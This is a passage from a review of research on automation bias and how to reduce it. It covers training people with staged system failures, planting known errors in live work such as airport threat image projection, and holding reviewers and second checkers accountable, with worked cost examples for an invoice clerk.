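Students whose training included missed alarms were not detectably less likely than the other group to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. About 74% of all the students followed it, with almost equal numbers in each group. Both groups had also checked the earlier diagnoses to the same extent, opening an average of 60% of the relevant readings.

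Checking did matter for this error, but the training had not changed how much students checked. The few students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

With 23 people, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a modest benefit. An earlier experiment found the reverse pattern, which strengthens the case that the effect is specific to the kind of failure people experience in training. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. According to Bahner and colleagues, those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not watch the system more closely in quiet periods. The finding about quiet periods came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers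 did not consider clear-cut.

People seem to learn about the kind of failure they have met, which may be reasonable. The students in the 2008 experiment who met two missed alarms had also seen the aid diagnose eight faults in training, all correctly. Their experience gave them a reason to check the system when no alarm sounded, but no reason to doubt a diagnosis.

Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one function of a system spread to others, which Bahner and colleagues acknowledge conflicts with their own result. Research on simple warning systems has also not settled how far responding to an alarm and relying on its silence are separate habits. If distrust does spread in some settings, training with one kind of failure would help protect people there against other kinds, but it would also make them doubt functions that work well.

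Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every main function of an automated system and the ways each can fail. For the clerk, this means practising with both double bills that the program fails to flag and wrong corrections that it proposes. It is unclear whether seeing one kind of failure makes people more careful about other kinds, for example, whether someone who has seen the program misread an amount becomes more careful about dates.

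### One earlier failure

The largest of the Berlin experiments, the second by Manzey and colleagues, tested exposure to a single wrong diagnosis. The 88 students used the most automated version of the aid, which was always right during practice. For half of the students, the first diagnosis of the actual session was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses, depending on the group, before a final wrong one.

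| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The catch rate was about 95% among students exposed to one earlier failure, compared with about 80% among those who were not. The difference is statistically significant, but one more error among the exposed students would have made it non-significant by the usual test.

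The count was six errors against none after five correct diagnoses, but three against two after 20. This could mean that the protection wears off as the aid keeps working well, or it could be chance, since each cell contains only 22 people. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but their study was too small to rule one out.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had already reported these results in 2010. The numbers of men and women and the counts in every cell are the same, so citing the two papers as separate confirmations counts the same 88 people twice. The 2010 paper describes the preparation more fully. The students practised for about four hours on one day and took a 45-minute test the next, and only those who passed took part in the experiment. They accepted wrong diagnoses even though they knew how to find the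 faults themselves.

The aid made its first error during the session, after a practice period without failures, so the experiment tested an early failure at work rather than one in training. A trainer could stage the same failure during practice, but the experiment did not compare the two.

### Trust recovers faster than checking declines

The students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Among those who saw no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and then fell sharply when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Among those who got a wrong diagnosis at the start, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. Their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. A second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first.

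Students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not narrow significantly as trust returned. Despite the extra checking, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to decide.

Manzey and colleagues explain the pattern with two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises people's trust in the system, so they check less. If nothing goes wrong as a result, they conclude that checking is unnecessary and do even less of it. A failure lowers trust and makes people check more, and its effect is much stronger than that of a correct diagnosis.

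The evidence for the first loop is weaker than for the second. Without an early failure, students' trust grew as the theory predicts, but they did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. They also did not make more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. A two-hour session may be too short for carelessness to become a habit, as it presumably would over months of routine work.

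Manzey and colleagues also conclude that the persistent checking made errors less likely. That is plausible, but their data support it only weakly. The checking figures come only from the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, and those groups made three and two errors. Most of the reduction in errors came from the groups with the shorter session.

Even so, the results help explain a claim in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. A good aid is almost always correct during ordinary practice, so people have more and more reason to stop checking it. In this experiment, one wrong diagnosis produced a clear change in errors, but 15 additional correct ones did not. Hours of practice are therefore a poor measure of how prepared people are unless the practice includes failures.

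Because trust and checking are different, an employer should evaluate such training by what the clerk does. Counting the delivery notes she opens would give better evidence than a questionnaire about trust, and counting the planted errors she catches would be better still. A questionnaire given a few weeks later might show that she trusts the program as much as ever, and the employer might wrongly conclude that the training has worn off.

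### A week between training and test

The Berlin experiments tested people within hours of the failure. Another experiment trained 45 participants for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task with an automatic system for repairing faults, then tested them a week later. During training, the system was fully reliable for some participants, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses for others, and sometimes missed faults for the rest. In the test, all of them worked for three hours with a system that failed in both ways.

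Participants who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. This agrees with the finding that exposure to missed alarms does not help people catch wrong diagnoses. Training with only one kind of failure may even do harm, because people who have learned that the system misses faults may trust its diagnosis more when it does report one. That explanation is a guess, but it gives trainers another reason to include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

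Across the experiment, automation bias led to many more errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Trust again followed a different pattern from checking. The three forms of training had left people with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test session, when everyone experienced both kinds of failure.

A week is still short compared with the months or years that pilots and control-room operators may go between failures. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory has to compress effects that normally develop over such periods into a couple of hours. Retention can be studied with this kind of simulation. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, measured how people performed and retained a complex task on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Any schedule for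 refresher training is guesswork without a retention study of failure exposure, which would ideally retest people after three, six and twelve months of work with a reliable aid.

### Drills that people see coming

A trainee in a scheduled drill usually knows that something is about to go wrong, and may even know what. She can therefore practise responding to a failure but not noticing one. Automation bias causes most of its harm before anyone notices the failure, when everything appears normal.

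The AutoCAMS experiments avoided part of this problem. In the study with 88 students, the researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks but ended the session after one block for some and four for the rest, so nobody could predict the final failure from the time elapsed. Students who had just watched the aid fail still had good reason to suspect that the experimenters had arranged another failure. A clerk back at work weeks after a course would have much less reason to expect one. Some of the benefit in the laboratory may therefore come from people guessing what the experiment was about.

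Another experiment tested how well people understood autopilots after training. In each of six scenarios, participants had to work out which failure had occurred and choose autopilot modes that still worked. Those who had explored the system themselves, with some guidance, were more likely than the other groups to diagnose the failures correctly. They also chose the best remaining mode faster than the control group. This supports letting trainees work failures out instead of giving them a list. But the participants knew that each scenario contained a failure, so the experiment did not measure whether they would have noticed one unprompted.

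A complete shutdown is the easiest failure to stage, since the trainer only has to switch off the aid, but it may also be the least useful. In an experiment on a simulated environmental control system, some participants lost their aid without warning after a series of perfect trials, and others received wrong advice from it. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. People know they have to do the work themselves when an aid shuts down, but they may not realize anything has changed when it starts giving wrong advice.

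Real failures can also be much more confusing than drills. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Pilots had a checklist for a tail control that moves on its own, which nominally covered an MCAS failure. In the two crashes of 2018 and 2019, the instrument failure that triggered MCAS also set off other alarms and false readings. The crews were already trying to diagnose several problems when the nose began to drop. A drill that presented only the tail problem, at an announced moment, would not have given pilots practice in recognising it among other problems.

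A harder drill would vary the timing and type of failures, separate them with long stretches of correct operation, and include some sessions without failures. Those sessions matter because a trainee who expects a failure every time can do well by distrusting everything. None of the experiments above directly compared predictable and unpredictable drills, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### What exposure costs

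Adding failures to training can take very little extra time or effort. In the 2008 experiment, both groups practised for the same hour and met the same number of faults, and the only difference was that the aid gave no alert for two of the faults in one group. An organisation that already trains people on a simulator can replace some correct outputs with wrong ones. Someone still has to choose realistic failures and make sure trainees learn about the ones they missed.

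An organisation without a simulator has to build one. Suppose an hour of practice raises the clerk's catch rate by 16 percentage points, as one earlier failure did in the experiment with 88 students. The program gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, and a missed error costs $1,000, so the training saves an average of $0.16 per invoice. At $36 an hour, the savings cover the clerk's time after 225 invoices. If the simulator costs $20,000 to build, covering that takes another 125,000 invoices. Only a large accounts department would process that many before a software update made the simulator out of date.

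This calculation assumes that the effect lasts and that she does not hold back more correct invoices than before. As with a briefing, a small rise in false rejections would cancel the gain, here about one more correct invoice held back in every 300. The AutoCAMS papers do not report how often exposed students rejected correct diagnoses. It is mildly reassuring that decision time did not differ significantly and that trust recovered.

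Training can also give people a false idea of how often a system fails. In the 2008 experiment, the aid missed a fifth of the faults during the exposed group's training. A trainee who took that rate as typical would monitor a system that misses one fault in 5,000 far too closely, until she had worked long enough without seeing a failure to stop. Trainers could tell people the true rate and explain that the practice session contains extra failures, although this might weaken the lesson.

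What people learn from a failure is specific to the function that failed, which limits that damage somewhat. In the AutoCAMS experiments, students who had seen the system fail to raise alarms checked its diagnoses no more than before, so they did not lose confidence in the diagnostic function, which had worked. Bahner and colleagues consider this ability to distinguish between functions desirable because it lets people trust each part of a system as much as it deserves.

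Because this learning is so specific, training has to cover more when a system can fail in many ways. The AutoCAMS aid has two main functions, and a short course can cover both. A chatbot that helps doctors can leave out a likely diagnosis, misstate a dose or invent a reference. If doctors learn as narrowly as the engineering students did, catching an invented reference in training would not make them check the dose. This extrapolates from students running a simulated plant, but it suggests that one demonstration of a chatbot making a mistake is unlikely to be enough.

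No course can include every failure, so trainers have to choose. The clerk will hear about underpayments anyway, because suppliers complain about them. The hour is better used on overpayments and double bills, which she may never learn about through her work.

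## Planting known errors in live work

After training, the clerk goes back to a program that is almost always right, and weeks may pass before she meets another error. Her employer can shorten that gap by planting known errors in her live work, such as an altered invoice among the day's real ones. Because the employer knows the right answer, it can keep a score and tell her at once whether she caught the error. Many airports do this with pictures of weapons. Most of the other evidence comes from laboratory searches for letters and simple shapes.

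### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed baggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

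Experts show a similar pattern. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that in a 2013 breast screening study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Some of that gap may have other causes, since people can read mammograms differently when no patient is waiting for the result.

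The effect may be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice recognising the rarest items, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

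When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to demand more evidence before they report one. They may also press the "nothing there" button out of habit. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their last answer eliminates the extra misses in some easy searches but not in harder ones, so habitual presses are only part of the cause.

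### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion (c) measures how much evidence she needs before she says "yes". Both come from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Suppose a searcher has a sensitivity of 2.5. With a criterion of −0.25, she misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 16% of the other images. If her criterion rises to 0.72, she misses 30% but raises a false alarm on only 2.4%. She sees as well as before and has traded one error for the other. (The miss rates match the 2005 experiment, but the false alarm rates are invented.)

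This is roughly what happens when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "no" by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, though some individual studies do find a loss. The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

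A higher threshold can be sensible when targets are rare, because most alarms are then false. It becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. But a remedy that only lowers the threshold will also produce more false alarms.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the threshold moved further when people received feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Planted errors can instead make errors seem common, because reviewers get feedback mainly on items that contain one.

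### Threat image projection

Airports plant images of weapons in the X-rays of passengers' bags, using a system called threat image projection (TIP). *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how it works. The system picks a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library. It chooses a position and angle for the weapon in the X-ray of the bag, then merges the two images so that colour and brightness match. The screener inspects the result and responds as usual. When she reports the weapon, a message tells her that it was fictitious.

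The system logs each response and calculates the screener's hit rate, the share of planted weapons she detects. At many airports, EU rules require a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the planted weapons. That figure may be a poor guide to how well they detect real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different screeners and different tests, so they can't be compared directly, but the high miss rates are a reason to be cautious about the 88%.

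Some planted weapons also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images. They judged that 34% had either a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the weapon appeared among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it appeared in a bag. The raters had just spent an hour learning what to look for, so screeners at work probably notice fewer flaws. When asked for a general impression, the raters judged only 14% of the images artificial.

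A screener who learns to spot badly merged images can earn a high score without getting better at finding weapons. The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms, so an employer would need to include items known to be correct and score those too.

Measuring one person's accuracy also takes many planted items. Suppose the clerk catches 80% of errors in the long run. With 20 planted invoices a month, her monthly score could easily fall anywhere between about 62% and 98% by chance alone. Narrowing that range to four points either side of 80% takes about 400 planted invoices. A manager who sends people for retraining after one bad month will often pick the wrong people.

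Some evidence suggests that TIP improves detection as well as measuring it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. However, airports that adopt TIP may differ in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified. The evidence that TIP measures how well screeners find planted weapons is therefore better than the evidence that it helps them find real ones.

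### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe's group tested short bursts of frequent targets in a simulated baggage search. As Chen and Howe describe it, participants searched 1,000 images without feedback, 2% of which contained a target. Between stretches of these images, they searched ten bursts of 40 images with feedback, and half of the images in the bursts contained targets. Their miss rate was then no higher in the 2% images than in the bursts. False alarms also rose, and participants' ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

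Two later studies tried bursts with professionals. One tested people who screen cell samples for cervical cancer. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested new airport security screeners. According to Chen and Howe, the bursts lowered the threshold in both studies and also improved sensitivity.

Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials. At 50 seconds an invoice, the clerk gets through three dozen in half an hour. If her work followed the same pattern, the effect of a burst on Monday morning would be gone by lunchtime.

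### Scattering planted targets through the work

Becker and colleagues compared planting targets in a single burst with scattering them through the session. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among similar Ls. Each session had 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of them with a T. The experimental sessions had another 50 trials with feedback. Both methods raised detection on the ordinary trials by about the same amount. Scattering avoids a long interruption and lets an employer follow performance through the day.

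In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. People trained on the simulated life-support system also learned narrowly from the failures they met. If an employer plants only double bills, the clerk probably won't catch more wrong amounts.

In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, although the students inspected no more items before giving up. They had started looking first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, which helps to explain the improvement. A fourth experiment showed that planted targets can help even without feedback, apparently because people come to expect more targets. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because, without it, a planted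 target that someone misses can't change what they expect.

False alarms stayed so rare in these experiments that Becker and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity in the usual way. They take the low rate as a sign of better sensitivity, but a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, so false alarms might have been rare anyway.

Chen and Howe used a harder task, in which students searched for faint, fuzzy discs that stood for tumours. Planting images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. They compared this with double reading, in which two people view each image, at the same workload. With planted images, students found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and students got no better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical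 trial.

Planting may not have caused all of those false alarms. In the planted condition, a second reviewer rechecked every suspected tumour that the first had rejected, and a "yes" from either reviewer was enough to count it as a tumour. That rule alone would raise both hits and false alarms. Even so, the two sets of experiments suggest that planting works best where reviewers can confidently recognise an error when they look at it.

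### Errors planted in AI output

These experiments all concern visual search, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewing AI-written code, moderation decisions or data labels. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnostic advice, and Kupfer and colleagues planted them in a hiring dashboard, but both teams did so to measure how people responded within a single study. Neither tested whether seeing planted errors helps people catch more real ones later, so the case for planting errors in live AI output rests largely on analogy with visual search.

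The analogy is closest in radiology, where the reviewer also searches an image, and weaker for chatbots, whose errors can take many forms. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples from one category, such as guns, knives and bombs, might make people better at finding weapons in general, but they did not test this. If practice on some kinds of error doesn't help people find others, each kind of chatbot error would need its own planted examples.

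In content moderation, the bias may even be in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged items one at a time against a vague category. When clear examples became rare and nobody gave feedback, people widened the category to include milder cases. A moderator who checks an AI filter might likewise start to overturn decisions she used to accept. Planting only errors could make that worse, which is another reason to plant some correct items too.

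### What planting costs

Suppose the clerk handles 1,000 real invoices, of which ten are wrong. Her employer adds 200 with planted errors, one for every five real invoices, as in Becker and colleagues' first experiment. Her catch rate rises by 7.6 percentage points, as in their eye-tracking experiment. Each planted invoice takes her 60 seconds, including feedback. She also spends four seconds (8%) longer on each real invoice, about the same percentage increase as in the time students in the first experiment took to decide that no target was present. As before, a missed error costs $1,000, a false rejection costs $50 and her time costs $36 an hour.

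| Per 1,000 real invoices | Gain or cost |
|---|---|
| Losses prevented | +$760 |
| Time on planted invoices | −$120 |
| Extra time on real invoices | −$40 |
| One more correct invoice in 100 held back | −$495 |
| Net gain | +$105 |

The result depends on how many extra false rejections planting causes. The employer would gain $600 if there were none, but lose $390 if there were two more in every 100 correct invoices. If only two invoices in 1,000 were wrong, planting would prevent $152 of losses and cost $160 in time, so the employer would lose money even with no extra false rejections.

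Planting fewer errors would save time but may also reduce the benefit. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, a letter that appeared in ten planted trials, alongside 150 ordinary ones, still became slightly easier to find. In the fourth experiment, which gave no feedback, the same number of planted trials had no detectable effect.

The clerk may also learn to recognise planted invoices, for example because they always come from the same invented supplier. Her score would then be misleading, and she might check the real invoices no better than before. Altered copies of past errors would be harder to recognise as planted than invented ones, but someone has to keep supplying new ones. It is less of a problem if she only knows that some invoices are planted. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted images in advance, since a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and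 detection still rose.

The fictitious weapons shown to airport screeners exist only on the screen, so nothing dangerous reaches the aircraft if a screener misses one. But a planted invoice could be paid, and a planted bug could end up in working software. In the example, the clerk misses about 49 of the 200 planted invoices. If the payment system failed to cancel one in 100 of those, the expected loss would be $488, more than four times the net gain. The employer therefore needs a system that cancels every planted invoice automatically, whatever the clerk decides, and someone has to test it before the first invoice is planted.

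## Accountability and second checkers

Employers can use planted errors to score each reviewer and then hold reviewers accountable for their scores. The clerk's manager could ask her each month to explain the errors she missed. A colleague could also recheck her invoices. Neither step requires changing the program, but both take staff time and may change how she treats correct invoices.

### Four meanings of accountability

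In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers define accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. These terms vary so much that two employers can both "hold staff accountable" and do almost opposite things.

Under process accountability, the clerk has to justify how she checked an invoice, even if the payment was right. She has to answer for wrong payments under outcome accountability, however carefully she checked. Legal responsibility is liability for the loss, which may fall on her, her employer or the company that sold the program. A felt sense of duty is her belief that getting the payments right is her job. She may have it even if nobody questions her, and a manager's questions may not create it.

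A system's design can also affect that sense of duty. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings, whose main concern is military systems, warns that accountability could decline if computers weaken users' sense of moral agency. Consistent with this, the NASA students who made more errors with the automated aid also tended to agree that it had let them off-load responsibility.

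### When having to justify a decision helps

Accountability can reduce biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when each happens in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. According to a summary by Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, they found that accountability helped most when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know.

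Both conditions have a plausible explanation. Someone who doesn't know the audience's opinion has to anticipate objections from several directions. If she knows it, agreeing takes less effort than thinking. And if she has already committed to a decision, she has a reason to defend it instead of examining it.

Suppose the clerk's manager chose the invoice program and often praises it. Asking the clerk to justify her decisions to that manager might make her follow the program more, because nobody will criticise her for agreeing with it. It would be better to have her justify them to an auditor whose opinion of the program she doesn't know. She should also know about the audit before she approves the payment, while she can still check the delivery note.

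According to Tetlock and Mellers, the benefits of accountability include better calibrated probability estimates and more serious attention to evidence against a hypothesis. In other experiments, accountability made people more defensive, more committed to failing projects and more easily distracted by weak evidence. It also made them more susceptible to plausible but wrong reasoning, which is a concern when a chatbot gives fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

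Results may also differ between the laboratory and a real organisation. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which staff from several agencies took part. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Many experiments have tested the effects of accountability, but far fewer have tested them in people supervising machines. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. In 2019, Wilkins found only two earlier studies that tested accountability with automation.

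### Judging the checking or the result

An employer can judge checkers by their results only if there are enough errors to catch. If a program gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong and a clerk handles 500 a month, she has about a 61% chance of seeing no wrong invoices in a given month. In those months, her record would be the same whether she checked every invoice or none.

Holding people accountable for outcomes also gives them a reason to manipulate the results. Tetlock and Mellers recount that the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. A reviewer whose bonus depends on her accuracy could similarly choose easy cases or argue that her errors were not errors.

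Process accountability avoids punishing people for bad luck, but it can lead them to open documents and tick boxes as a formality. Tetlock and Mellers add that people may devote attention to convincing their superiors that they are rigorous, which leaves less for the task.

Holding people accountable for both process and outcome may work better than either alone. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for process, and shared knowledge more effectively than those who answered only for outcomes. But forecasters learn how their predictions turned out, and a reviewer, such as a clerk checking invoices, may never learn that an output she approved was wrong. Her employer could plant errors so that some outcomes are known, and could also ask her to explain how she checked a few ordinary invoices.

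### Students and pilots

One of the two automation studies Wilkins found was an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Participants showed less automation bias, making fewer omission and commission errors, when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In either case, a missed event would count against them. An employer that holds staff accountable for speed would give them an incentive to check less.

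Wilkins points out that the earlier accountability studies also had a researcher present who acted as an authority figure. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having someone in charge nearby, which a reviewer who works alone and expects an audit in three months would not have.

The results from professional pilots were less encouraging. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) presented two concurrent studies of simulated flight, one with students and one with commercial pilots. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. In both studies, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but for the pilots this finding came from a later analysis that sorted them by whether they reported feeling accountable.

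That analysis shows only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign pilots to face demands for accountability but not to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots who had checked carefully may also have been more willing to call themselves accountable afterwards. Making pilots feel more accountable therefore might not reduce errors.

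The early reports made the evidence look stronger than it was. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also reported less bias among people in two samples who saw themselves as accountable. The title implies that accountability caused the improvement, but the result is again a difference between people who did and did not feel accountable. The two 1996 reports share most of their authors and probably describe the same participants, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

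The accountability imposed in the experiment may have added little for the pilots because they already answer to their airline, their regulator and their passengers. If so, accountability should help most where reviewers currently answer to nobody. This is a guess, and a single non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit for pilots. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a reminder of legal responsibility also did not significantly increase checking, although the participants were mostly students.

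Wilkins tested accountability without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared, their own scores and the partner's score, but not in the combined score or any of six workload ratings. They also didn't differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether expecting an interview made people feel more accountable. The task did not measure whether people caught errors.

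### Dividing responsibility between a doctor and an AI

A manager can also state how much responsibility belongs to the person and how much to the machine's maker. Liu and Wu tested this in a randomised trial between December 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They enrolled 105 licensed physicians in China and analysed results from 96, excluding nine who failed attention checks.

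Each physician worked through ten written cases, five easy and five difficult. For each case, she made a diagnosis and rated her confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). She could revise her diagnosis only if ChatGPT's was different; otherwise she moved on to the next case.

The groups differed in what they read about responsibility before starting and in a prompt shown during each case. One group read that it had full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another that it shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The "dynamic" group saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received no statement about responsibility.

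| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) |

The dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the control group. Telling physicians that they carried full responsibility made almost no difference to their accuracy on average, but the trial was too small to rule out a gain or loss of nearly one case in ten. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

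Liu and Wu suggest that the equal group may have felt less personally responsible, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. However, they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

The trial also doesn't show directly that reminders help physicians catch AI errors. Liu and Wu do not report how often ChatGPT was wrong, so nobody can calculate a catch rate or a false rejection rate from their results. The dynamic group agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. If the advice was mostly right, much of the improvement could have come from accepting good advice that other physicians rejected.

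The equal group's result is harder to explain. The group started with about the same accuracy as the dynamic group and revised its diagnoses about as often, but its final accuracy was 22 points lower. Perhaps the reminders helped physicians choose which diagnoses to change. With only 24 physicians in each group, small differences in starting accuracy and in how often they revised may also have contributed.

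Physicians in the dynamic group were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.040 in the dynamic group, 0.150 in the control group and 0.383 in the equal group. Liu and Wu define the gap as the difference between confidence and correctness, and they probably compared each physician's average confidence with her average accuracy. If they had calculated it separately for each case, a gap of 0.040 would mean that physicians had almost no confidence in their wrong diagnoses. When averages are compared, a physician who is 70% confident in every diagnosis and gets seven in ten right has no gap, even though her confidence doesn't indicate which three are wrong.

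Some details of the trial call for caution. The participants knew which statement about responsibility they had received. Liu and Wu filed a plan elsewhere before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They describe simple random assignment, which would produce exactly 24 physicians in each analysed group only about once in 1,000 trials. The trial platform may have balanced the groups or replaced excluded participants, which could be harmless, but Liu and Wu do not explain the equal group sizes.

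A reminder triggered by disagreement also can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. In this trial, those cases ended without another look. Liu and Wu suggest that in routine work, physicians might start to ignore a reminder that appears at every disagreement.

### Two people checking the same answer

Hospitals often ask two nurses to check high-risk medicines, and many breast-screening programmes have two specialists read each mammogram. Each person is meant to catch what the other misses. Whether they do depends on how independently they work and whether each still does a full check.

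Suppose the clerk catches 60% of wrong invoices and a colleague who checks them separately also catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, the colleague catches 60% of the errors the clerk missed, and together they catch 84%. But each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. If both catch rates fell to about 37%, together they would catch about 60%, no more than the clerk originally caught alone.

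In the NASA crew study, having a busy second person did not reduce errors. Either diffusion of responsibility or a shortage of attention could explain this.

A colleague who sees the clerk's approval before checking an invoice has another reason to look less closely, because the program's output and the clerk's approval both suggest that the invoice is correct. But the approval may add little information if the clerk followed the program. Tetlock and Mellers mention related problems with peer review, where reviewers can miss errors because they all think alike or because someone senior has intimidated them.

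Even if the colleague can't see the clerk's decision, both people can make the same mistake if they start from the program's recommendation. The check would be more independent if the colleague compared the invoice with the purchase order and delivery note without seeing either the decision or the recommendation.

The table below compares the labour cost of three second checks, using invented catch rates. The program gets ten of 1,000 invoices wrong, and the clerk misses four of those errors. The colleague also earns $36 an hour and looks at all 1,000 invoices.

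| How the colleague checks | Share of the clerk's misses caught | Time per invoice | Extra errors caught | Labour cost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, with unrelated misses | 60% | 50 seconds | 2.4 | $208 |
| Separately, but with similar blind spots | 30% | 50 seconds | 1.2 | $417 |
| Quickly, after seeing the clerk's approval | 10% | 10 seconds | 0.4 | $250 |

The quick look has a fairly low cost per error caught because it takes little time. But it leaves 3.6 of the ten errors uncaught, compared with 1.6 after a separate check whose misses are unrelated to the first checker's. An employer that considers only the cost per error could choose a cheap check that catches almost nothing. The employer could also record that two people approved every invoice, which would make the process look safer than it is.

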